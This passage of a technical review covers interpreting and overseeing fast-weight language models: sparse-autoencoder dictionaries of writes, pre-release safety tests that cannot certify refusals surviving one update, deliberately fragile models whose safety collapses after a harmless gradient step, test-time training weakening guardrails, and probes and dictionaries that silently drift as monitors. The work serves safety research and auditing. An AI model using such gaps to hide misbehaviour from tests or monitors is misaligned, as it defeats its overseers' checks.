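Young makes every SAE atom a rank-1 matrix p rᵀ, where r acts as the key and p as the value. For a 128 by 128 matrix, this takes 256 numbers per atom. An ordinary SAE could be trained on such matrices flattened into vectors of 16,384 entries, but its atoms would usually have high rank when reshaped into matrices, so one atom could mix up to 128 writes.

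The training data came from running Qwen3.5-0.8B on 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. For each head studied, an SAE learned to reconstruct the matrix W_t from about 32 of the SAE's 2,048 atoms at a time. In the main example, a head in layer 9, only 316 atoms were ever active on the validation texts. One is active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another at pieces of newly introduced names.

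The SAE learns to reconstruct the accumulated matrix, not the individual writes, so an atom that accurately describes what many tokens have left in the matrix may still be a poor substitute for what one token adds.

### Swapping a write for an atom

Young tests whether atoms can substitute for the model's own writes by removing the write at one token, inserting the most active atom at the strength the SAE gives it, and letting the model continue. The KL divergence measures how far the final predictions move from the original ones. For comparison, Young also deletes the write without replacing it, or replaces it with a random atom at the same strength.

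| Layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B | KL with the atom (median) | KL with deletion | KL with a random atom | Atom beats deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

The atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of all 4,851 positions. The figure was between 83% and 93% in the other layer 9 heads with active atoms, and 88.1% in a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters.

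An atom only has to preserve a little of the write's effect to beat deletion. Swapping in a typical atom still changed the model's most likely next token about 40% of the time, compared with 63% to 70% for deletion.

It is also unclear what the atoms preserve. Of the 316 active atoms, 222 resemble the writes they replace, with an average cosine of 0.26 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Even at the best possible strength, an atom with that cosine is 97% as far from the write as no write would be. The other 94 atoms hardly resemble the writes, yet those tested beat deletion almost as often as the first group, 89.0% of the time against 91.4%. Beating deletion is therefore weak evidence that an atom describes the write it replaces.

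The effect sizes are puzzling too. Deleting one write in one head moved the predictions by a median of 1 to 3 nats, a large effect, but in another test, deleting every firing of the 222 atoms raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token. Young doesn't reconcile the two results, so the ranking of atom, deletion and random atom is more trustworthy than the sizes.

A simpler method did just as well in the main model. It trains an ordinary SAE on the long vector, folds the SAE's reconstruction back into a matrix and takes the nearest rank-1 matrix. In the layer-9 head, this method beat deletion 91.4% of the time, against 91.3% for the rank-1 atoms. On Mamba-2, the rank-1 atoms did better, with 82.9% against 76.3% in a head-to-head test.

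### From a write to a word

Young also derives a formula for how a write affects the model's next word. Suppose someone adds a small extra write ε p rᵀ to a Gated DeltaNet matrix at token s, and the text stays the same. The altered and the original matrix then receive the same later writes, which cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The difference Δ between them follows

Δ_t = α_t Δ_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

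where α is the forget gate and β the write strength. The erasing part matters only if a later key overlaps with r. If the later keys are nearly at right angles to r, the difference just shrinks:

Δ_t ≈ ε G p rᵀ, with G = α_(s+1) α_(s+2) … α_t

Reading it with the query q_t gives ε G (r · q_t) p, so the head's output moves along p. A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector with that token's output embedding. Let e be this embedding, translated into the head's own coordinates. If the later layers pass the change on unaltered, then

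change in logit ≈ ε G (r · q_t) (p · e)

The effect is the product of the write strength, the forget gates, the match between atom and query, and the match between atom and output embedding. Suppose the strength is 1, the two matches are 0.5 and 2, and there are ten gates of 0.9, which give a G of 0.35. The logit then rises by 1 × 0.35 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.35, which multiplies the token's odds by about 1.4. After fifty such gates, the rise would be only 0.005.

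The weakest assumption is that later layers pass the change on unaltered, because they can rotate, amplify or suppress it. Young absorbs these effects into G. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G is chosen by least squares to best match the measured effects.

### How a formula can fit at 0.98 and at −0.06

R² measures how well predictions match measurements. A value of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. Across 50 atoms at four strengths, with 500 prompts each, the formula had a median R² of 0.98, and all 200 values were at least 0.95.

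In a second test, Young picked a target token, used the formula to find the write that should raise its logit most, and made that write at one position. Over 2,000 trials, the pooled R² was −0.06, but the logit moved in the predicted direction 84.6% of the time, and the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.08.

Both results are possible because the first test fits the scale of the effect to the data, while in the second the formula has to predict it. Suppose the formula predicts changes of 1 and 2 in each of two contexts, and the measured changes are 0.2 and 0.4 in the first context and 3 and 6 in the second. Fitting G separately in each context gives a perfect match. Without any fitting, the same four predictions have an R² of −0.05, even though every sign is right.

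The value of 0.98 holds for tokens near the top of the model's ranking, but it falls to about 0.05 by rank 50. So the formula describes the form of the effect well in this one head, but it can't predict how large a new edit's effect will be.

It can still help in choosing an edit. Young wrote the recommended direction at three consecutive positions, at three times the strength of the model's own writes. Target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared within the next 20 tokens every time, up from 33% without the edit. However, the numbers of prompts, positions and trials imply only two such tokens. Targets that the model had ranked much lower never appeared.

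Removing an atom had a smaller effect. At 150 positions where one atom fired, deleting the write lowered the log-probability of the token it promoted most by a median of 0.116 nats. That token typically ranked around 68,000th, so the change would not have been noticeable in the output.

### Where the replacement test fails

| Model | Typical cosine between matching atoms and writes | Atom beats deletion |
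|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.26 | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 0.06 | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 1.00 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.15 | 48% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 0.18 | 45.3% |

In the last three models, the atoms did no better than a coin flip. DeltaNet's result is the strangest, because six of its atoms matched the writes almost perfectly. Young points out that this model has no forget gate, so old writes accumulate in its matrix and one direction comes to dominate. The atoms learn that average direction, which is of little help in replacing what a single token adds.

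Young argues that the SAE for Qwen3.5-4B was not undertrained, because its reconstruction error was a quarter of the error in the smaller model. This comparison is unreliable because the error depends on how large the numbers in a matrix are, and it varied about fortyfold between heads of a single layer in the smaller model. The broader explanation, that rebuilding a matrix and replacing a write are different goals, is more convincing. Young suggests training future atoms to match the writes directly.

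The logit formula also failed outside its original setting, with an R² of −0.05 on Qwen3.5-4B and −0.07 on Mamba-2. The edits that had made target tokens appear had no effect on Mamba-2. In the larger Qwen model, though, strengthening layer-9 atoms that respond to the ends of sentences reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens, while strengthening random atoms slightly increased them. A similar edit in layer 12, meant to change how often the model capitalised words, had no effect.

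The atoms also depend on the random seed. When Young repeated the training with other seeds, fewer than 1% of atoms recurred with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although the number of atoms that resembled writes stayed about the same. An atom labeled "newly introduced name" in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in a dictionary trained with another seed.

### How much of the matrix a model uses

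A dictionary for W_t would be easier to learn if the model used only a small part of the matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 matrices at right angles to each other, and its singular values are their strengths. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) measures a matrix's effective rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. If a matrix has 128 equal singular values, its effective rank is 128. If one is 10 and the other 127 are 1, the effective rank is only 2.3.

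In a DeltaNet with 370 million parameters, the effective rank averaged 5.3% of the maximum, or about 7 out of 128, and ranged from 1% to 16% across heads. In the larger DeltaNet where Young's replacement test failed, the effective rank was 1.02.

Nazari and Rusch tested whether the rest was needed by removing half the entries of every key and query, which also removes half the columns of W_t, and then briefly fine-tuning the models.

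| Model | Matrix | Finding a hidden item in 4,000 tokens | RULER at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | Full | 81.3% | 38.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | Halved | 61.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (hybrid) | Full | 100% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B (hybrid) | Halved | 100% | 93.6% |

The smaller Gated DeltaNet seemed to lose very little on ordinary tasks. Its average score on standard tests fell from 59.4% to 58.0%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, perhaps because of the fine-tuning. But the large drop in recall suggests that the weaker directions held information. Effective rank measures how strength is distributed, so a delivery date could be stored in one of 127 weak directions while a single strong one dominates the measure.

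The hybrid lost almost nothing, which fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that the softmax layers look up the value. The linear layers may need less room if they mainly track the question.

Nazari and Rusch also prove that rotating all keys and queries together leaves a DeltaNet layer's reads unchanged, so single columns of W_t need not mean anything by themselves, and researchers have to look for directions. Nazari and Rusch further prove that an uneven W_t can magnify errors. At an effective rank of 5.3% of the maximum, a small relative error in the query can, in the worst case, become at least 4.3 times as large in the output.

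### Splitting fixed weights into simple parts

Other researchers have tried to break fixed weight matrices into interpretable parts. Singular values are one way to do this, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that the resulting parts can't separate mechanisms in superposition, where a matrix holds more mechanisms than it has dimensions. Its own method learns the parts, but each part is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) needs less compute because it uses rank-1 parts of single matrices, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends that method to transformers.

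In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a small language model into parts. These matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Nearly all the rest belong to the token embeddings, which the researchers left whole. A second network predicts which parts the model needs for each token. Training wholly or partially removes combinations of the other parts and penalises any change in the model's predictions. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the predictions as much as possible, so two parts that cancel each other out can't both pass as unnecessary.

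The decomposition yielded about 10,000 parts in use, of which a token needed 205 on average. Many have a recognisable role. When the model ran on only the parts it supposedly needed, its loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about where the original model had been after a tenth of its training. An optimised search could also still find ways of removing supposedly unnecessary parts that changed the predictions, by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps.

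The method may not work as well in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in Gemma-2-2B and one in Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four texts that activated the same part and one that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The language model was right 20% and 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they used their own method instead, it was right 62% and 57% of the time.

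Cao and colleagues train the parts of their decomposition to reproduce the matrix's own output, and tie each part to a feature in the model's activations. They argue that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that activations are needed to choose between them. Their comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the older method, which its developers designed and tuned to decompose all the layers of a small model together.

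### A matrix that lasts one episode

No one seems to have published an attempt to use these parameter decompositions on fast weights. One obstacle is the amount of data. Bushnaq and colleagues used about 13 billion tokens to decompose weights that stayed the same throughout. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, each version of W_t receives only one query before the next write changes it. Researchers could save one version, block further writes and test it with many queries, but they would have to train a new decomposition for every matrix they wanted to explain.

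With few queries, a decomposition can also fit perfectly without explaining how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of inventing one part per input, each built to produce the right output for that input alone, which makes the decomposition a lookup table. Their removal test is meant to rule this out, but it needs enough varied inputs to expose parts that interfere with each other.

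A linear-attention matrix already splits exactly into what remains of each token's write, and these parts show how the matrix was actually formed. Researchers lack a way to recognise writes in different texts that do the same thing. It therefore makes more sense to learn one dictionary from many episodes and use it to describe each new matrix. WriteSAE is an early version of this approach.

In test-time training on MLP layers, the fast weights start from a learned matrix that researchers can decompose before release. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing the gradients of ordinary training in terms of a model's existing parts, to see which ones a training step strengthens or weakens. They also suggest decomposing the weight difference from fine-tuning. Once they have decomposed the starting matrix, researchers could do the same with the update that In-Place Test-Time Training makes after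 each chunk of text.

Whether this would work depends on how much of an update the existing parts can express. The largest matrices in Bushnaq and colleagues' model have 2.36 million entries and at most 3,584 parts each. Weighted sums of those parts cover no more than 0.15% of the dimensions in which such a matrix can change, so a random update would fall almost entirely outside them. Real updates are not random, but one that stores a new fact may well pair a familiar key with a value that no existing part pairs it with. Matching each write's key and value vectors separately would allow for such combinations.

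These parts vary between training runs too. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part from one run with the most similar part from another, and the average cosine similarity was only 0.28. An investigator can still compare episodes by using the same dictionary for all of them. But if a second dictionary gives a different description of the same update, there is no obvious way to decide which is right.

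## What tests before release show about a model that changes later

Before a company releases a language model, testers ask it thousands of questions and check for harmful or dishonest answers. The results are useful only if the model people later use behaves like the one that was tested. If the weights change during use, the model may start to behave differently. Whether the tests are still useful then depends largely on whether the same kind of change was already happening during them.

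### Alignment before and after an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, define two properties that are easy to confuse. Let O be a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of a question x and an answer y that the model should not give. A model f with weights θ is aligned as tested if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

Suppose someone then takes one gradient step on some data V, with loss L and step size α:

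θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; V)

The model stays aligned after an update on V if f with the new weights θ′ also avoids every forbidden pair, whatever the step size. A step size of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so any model that stays aligned after the update was also aligned before it.

These definitions are narrow. A model that produces only gibberish counts as aligned because it never gives a forbidden answer. The second definition covers only one step, so a model that passes might fail after a hundred steps.

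Bakman and colleagues prove that no test of inputs and outputs alone can certify that a model's refusals will survive a single update step, even on harmless data such as a mathematics problem. The theorem holds for any choice of forbidden input-output pairs and update data, apart from some degenerate cases, even if the tester can ask unlimited questions.

The reason is that two networks can compute the same function and still have different gradients. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 1, it returns every input unchanged. With weights of 4 and 0.25, it does the same, so no question can tell the two versions apart. Now train both for one step on the same example, where an input of 1 should give 2. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, the first version's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, and it returns 1.21.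 The second version's weights become 4.025 and 0.65, and it returns 2.62. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, which the outputs don't reveal. (Tang and colleagues used the same fact to explain why deeper memories are hard to train.)

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that for a well-behaved model, there can be another that gives the same answers but misbehaves after one update. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models, and Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether it does.

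The proof also uses a simple network and updates only its last two layers. Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile versions of two language models to show that the problem can occur in such models. The table gives the share of safe responses on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, before and after one gradient step on harmless data.

| Model | Before the update | After a step on general instructions | After a step on mathematics problems |
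|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 85.2% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 85.3% |

A tester would have seen no warning sign in the fragile models' scores before the update, and the fragile Mistral even looked safer than the ordinary one. But unlike the models in the proof, the fragile and ordinary models do not behave identically before the update, so a more thorough set of questions might have told them apart.

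The ordinary models, which are more relevant to everyday use, held up fairly well. Llama hardly changed. Mistral's score fell by up to 6.6 points, which Bakman and colleagues count as stable, though that may not be stable enough for a company that updates its model thousands of times a day. The researchers suspect that milder forms of the problem, such as misbehaviour that appears only after many harmless updates, may occur naturally. Earlier studies they review found that longer fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

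By a second theorem, the number of forbidden answers a network can hide this way may grow in proportion to its number of parameters. The matching experiment varied the number of trainable parameters in a single 3-billion-parameter model, so it provides little evidence about how a much larger model would behave, although the abstract describes it as evidence about model scale. A model with a greater capacity to hide misbehaviour also doesn't necessarily contain more of it.

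The theorem's most important practical gap is that it doesn't cover testers who have the weights. They can take the gradient step themselves and query the updated model, which would reveal the difference at once in the two-weight example. Bakman and colleagues call for tests of this kind. Choosing the update data is difficult, though. The fragile Llama looked almost normal after a step on mathematics problems, so a tester who tried only those would have passed it.

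### Updates that already run during testing

In a linear-attention layer or a built-in TTT layer, the fast weights change during the tests just as they do after release. In the definitions above, θ contains only the slow weights, and the changes to the fast weights are part of how f computes its answer. The slow weights stay the same after release, so the theorem about updates to θ doesn't apply. A test of Kimi K3 includes its fast weights because the model can't produce an answer without writing to them.

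Such a test covers the update rule, but only for the inputs and lengths that the testers tried. A short test may not trigger any update. End-to-End TTT takes its first gradient step after 1,000 tokens, and Universal TTT first writes to its memory after 4,096. If a tester asks a 30-token harmful question and gets a 300-token answer, the fast weights stay at their starting values. A developer could run thousands of such tests and learn nothing about the model after an update.

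Longer use can bring out failures that short tests miss. LaCT's passkey recall, for example, was perfect at the training length but failed on longer texts. That test measured memory, and refusals may last better or worse than recall does. Testing Tandon and colleagues' base models wouldn't show which, because they have no safety training.

A better test would repeat the same question after histories of different lengths and kinds, including long stretches of the model's own text. An ordinary transformer can also behave differently after 100,000 tokens of conversation, but fast weights give testers another reason to check, particularly in designs that change MLP layers.

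Test results also depend on resetting the fast weights between conversations. Suppose testers start every conversation from the learned starting weights, but an operator later saves each customer's fast weights from one session to the next. The slow weights and the update rule are unchanged, but the model now starts conversations in states the testers never tried.

### Tuning that starts after the tests

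An operator may instead fine-tune a finished model on each input. Testers examined the model with weights θ, but users get answers from the model with fine-tuned weights θ′. The parameters that fine-tuning changes were fixed during the tests, so the theorem applies directly.

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) had models adapt to unaltered harmful prompts before answering them. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average, with little effect on the largest models. The weights were reset to their starting values after every answer, so a reset alone doesn't prevent this increase.

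An operator can close part of the gap by repeatedly testing the whole procedure of adapting the model, asking the question and resetting. The update then runs during the tests, as it does in a built-in layer. But developers can carry out safety training with a built-in layer's updates switched on, while a finished model received its safety training with fixed weights. The operator can also choose other data or more steps later, and each new choice needs its own tests.

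Some designs fall between the two cases. In-Place TTT converts a finished model through further training, so tests of the original model don't apply to the converted one, but tests of the converted model include the updates it makes during inference. A hypernetwork generates an adapter from each document, so testers can try many documents and question the model with each adapter. A model that uses reasoning to produce its own weight edits is harder to test before release, because nobody can list all the edits it might make.

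### The EU AI Act

Lawmakers have dealt with the related problem of products that keep learning after a regulator or the manufacturer has assessed them. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, in the European Commission's online text, describes adaptiveness as the ability to self-learn, which lets a system change while in use.

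Read literally, this would include every language model with linear attention. But the Act's specific duties concern high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, and they seem aimed at lasting changes. A matrix that returns to its starting value after each conversation leaves the product as it was at assessment. The Act doesn't say how long a change must last to count as learning, so a system that adapts to one task for a week is a borderline case.

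Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. If they continue to learn, developers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats these loops as one way the data a system receives in use can drift from the data developers tested it on. End-to-End TTT contains such a loop by design, since it takes gradient steps on the text it has just generated.

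Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) after any substantial modification. Changes in a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds the condition that the original assessment must have covered them.

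How much this exception allows depends on what counts as determining a change in advance. A provider can specify which parameters may change, by what rule, how far and when they reset, but not the resulting weights, because those depend on text that nobody has written yet. Since the exception applies to changes in the system "and its performance", the provider would probably need evidence of how well the system works after it has adapted, as well as a description of the update rule. Bakman and colleagues' theorem implies that questioning the model before any update can't provide that evidence, so the assessment would have to include updated versions of the model.

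The EU has separate rules for medical devices, with their own assessment procedure. In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells finds it unclear how the exception fits with those rules.

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain uses in biometrics and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under other EU safety laws.

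Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that releases a continually learning system in November 2027 could argue that the system's design has stayed the same, even though its weights change every day, because the update rule has not changed. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed.

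The Act also relies on monitoring products after release. According to Recital 155, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

### Change plans for medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a more detailed approach to devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain:

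- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. The manufacturer has to follow the plan exactly, and a change outside the plan can still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

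The plan must also state whether the changes will be automatic or involve a person, and whether they will apply to every device or differ between patients or hospitals, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Automatic changes include what National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance* calls continuous learning. A device that updated some of its weights for each patient would be making automatic, local changes.

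This approach suits a manufacturer that retrains a model every few months and can validate each new version before installing it. If a model takes a gradient step every 1,000 tokens, no person could check each version before use. The manufacturer would have to validate the update rule on many sample patients or build an automatic check into the device. The FDA might then reasonably treat the updates as part of how the device works rather than as a series of modifications.

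There is little experience to go on. Healthcare Dive reported in late 2024 that the FDA had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. Change control plans of any kind are also rare. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. Researchers could find a protocol for making the changes for 83% of those 43 devices and an impact assessment for 72%.

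## Monitoring, limiting and undoing weight changes during use

Tests before release can't cover every state that a model's fast weights may reach, so some oversight has to happen while the model runs. An operator can monitor the model's activations and record, inspect, limit or reverse its weight changes. Researchers developed most of these methods for ordinary fine-tuning, in which the weights change once and then stay fixed. They often don't know how well the methods work on weights that change every few seconds.

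### Probes after the weights change

A probe needs only one dot product per check, so an operator can run it on every token. But it was trained on activations from one set of weights. If the weights change, the information it detects may move to another direction, and the probe may stop working without anyone noticing.

Probes that detect harmful requests have held up fairly well after fine-tuning. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained a probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors. One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, and the other was a chat model from the base model's developer. Tsatsos measured AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one (guessing gives 0.5). AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed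 by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

The probes could still work despite this because movement at right angles to a probe's direction doesn't change its score. Even rotating the relevant direction has little effect at first. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds, a 30-degree rotation leaves cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between their scores.

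However, AUC measures only how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. An operator who checked only AUC would have missed this increase in false alarms.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The study fine-tuned a model on 30 personas, trained a new probe for each persona, and compared the old and new probes on the original and fine-tuned models. Replacing the probe shifted the scores about as much as fine-tuning did, but the interaction between the two was about a fifth as large. The probe's direction had mostly survived fine-tuning, though scores from the old and new probes were not directly comparable.

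Some probes keep working through much larger changes. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), researchers trained a probe 200,000 steps into a model's training to predict whether the model would solve a task. The probe still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the end of the model's training. Probes that used a low-rank adapter went out of date because the adapter had learned to modify particular weights that kept changing.

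The size of a change is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Tsatsos found no clear relation between rotation and lost accuracy, and *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that closer alignment between two models doesn't mean probes transfer better. An operator therefore has to test the probe on labelled examples from the changed model.

None of these experiments deliberately varied fast weights. In a model with linear attention, a probe's training data already includes the effects of writes to those weights, but only for texts of the length used to train the probe. Short prompts like the ones Tsatsos used would never trigger an update in End-to-End TTT.

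### Dictionaries after the weights change

Sparse autoencoders can also mislead in a less obvious way. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the corresponding chat models. The autoencoders reconstructed the new activations only about 7% to 8% worse, and most of that decline came from switching to chat text rather than from the change in the model.

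But at tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, only 10% to 50% of the atoms active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 atoms in each version of Gemma-2-2B that responded most specifically to harmful instructions, and only five atoms were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's 64 atoms lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's atoms lowered it only to about 70%. A monitor tracking atoms chosen before the fine-tuning would have missed most of the atoms that controlled refusals afterward.

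Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is still useful for monitoring. Reconstruction isn't always good, either. Earlier work that Tsatsos reviews found that the base model's dictionary worked almost perfectly on the chat version of Mistral-7B but poorly on the chat version of the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Other common scores are also weak evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries whose entries stayed at random values scored 0.49 on a test of causal edits, compared with 0.53 for trained ones.

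A dictionary of writes, such as the one in WriteSAE, should be less affected by changes during an episode, because the slow weights that produce the writes stay fixed and the dictionary was trained on fast weights from many texts.

### Recording and replaying an episode

An operator who keeps the slow weights and a log of all tokens can recompute the fast weights at any point. The operator can instead store the fast weights directly. The table compares the options for a text of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number. The last column assumes a model with 48 layers, 32 heads per layer and one 128 by 128 matrix per head.

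| What the operator stores | Numbers per head | One head | All 1,536 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state after every token | 16,384 per token | 3.3 GB | 5.0 TB |
| The key and value of every write | 256 per token | 51 MB | 79 GB |
| The state after every 1,000 tokens | 16,384 per 1,000 tokens | 3.3 MB | 5.0 GB |
| The tokens only (4 bytes each) | – | – | 0.4 MB |

Recording the writes takes one sixty-fourth of the space needed to record all the states. The gates must also be recorded, which adds two numbers per token in Gated DeltaNet and 129 in Kimi Delta Attention. With these records, an investigator can reconstruct one head without running the rest of the model.

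The token log is tiny because all the heads share it, but recovering a state near the end means reprocessing almost the whole text. Occasional snapshots avoid most of that work. To recover the state at token 60,312, the operator loads the snapshot from token 60,000 and reruns 312 tokens. For a hybrid model, the operator also needs the cache entries for the first 60,000 tokens and the last few inputs to any short convolution.

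Snapshots are larger in test-time training on MLP layers. In the 760-million-parameter End-to-End TTT model, 88 million weights change every 1,000 tokens. Saving them takes 176 MB per update, or 17.6 GB for the whole text.

A replay may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) describes three equivalent ways to compute a linear-attention layer: token by token, in chunks, or for the whole text at once. These methods add the same numbers in different orders. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because it rounds 100.4 down each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

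Software usually generates text token by token but processes a prompt in chunks, so replaying a conversation as one long prompt can produce slightly different fast weights. Using the logged tokens at least prevents these differences from changing the text during the replay. An exact match probably requires the same software, hardware and order of operations. There seems to be little published work on how closely replayed fast weights match the originals in practice.

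Missing information causes larger errors. The log has to contain everything the model received, including images and search results, as well as the random choices made when fine-tuning on an input. The operator also has to keep old versions of the slow weights.

Replay is hardest when learning persists across users. If a conversation on Monday changes the weights that another customer uses on Tuesday, replaying the second conversation requires the first one too. After a year, replaying one conversation could require millions of earlier ones in their original order, and customers may have had some of them deleted. The operator would then have to rely on saved copies of the weights.

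### Finding out what a change does

A replay recovers the numbers in a changed matrix but doesn't explain them. Researchers have had some success in explaining the changes that fine-tuning makes. The method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) works as follows:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
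2. Average the difference between the two models at each position.
3. Translate these averages into related words. Also add them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning.
4. Give the results to an AI agent, which guesses the purpose of the fine-tuning and can test its guess by questioning both models.

The researchers tried this on 33 models trained on unusual material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. With five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

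These traces probably come from overfitting. The training examples all had something in common, so the model learned to represent it all the time. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents mostly failed. Broad chat training also left little or no trace. A model that updates its weights during use trains on whatever it reads, so the method might reveal that it has adapted to a long contract, but not what it has picked up from a week of varied work.

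Another approach is to train the model to describe its own changes. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to talk about a particular topic only after a secret code. They trained one adapter on 4,660 of these copies to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On unseen copies of Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

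But the adapter learned only this kind of change. When the copies had learned news stories instead, the adapter scored 1.25, close to the 1.00 without an adapter. A version trained to report the secret codes got none of 100 right in any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that working backwards to the input that triggers a behaviour is harder than reporting the behaviour.

More varied training data seems to help. In *LoRAcles*, Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used up to 100,000 adapters to train language models to read an adapter's weights and answer questions about it. These models achieved the best results on AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours, and had some success at describing triggers. However, their answers also include false claims and cover only the most noticeable changes. *WaXup* (2026) also tries to improve such systems through their training data, and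 suggests that they could serve as a ready-made tool for checking future models.

Fast weights may suit this approach well. Reading a document with known contents produces a labelled weight change in a single pass, so a developer could collect many examples with little compute. One complication is that different pairs of low-rank matrices can have the same product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every adapter to a standard form, and can then predict what it does and how well it performs without running the base model.

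### Whether an audit can keep up

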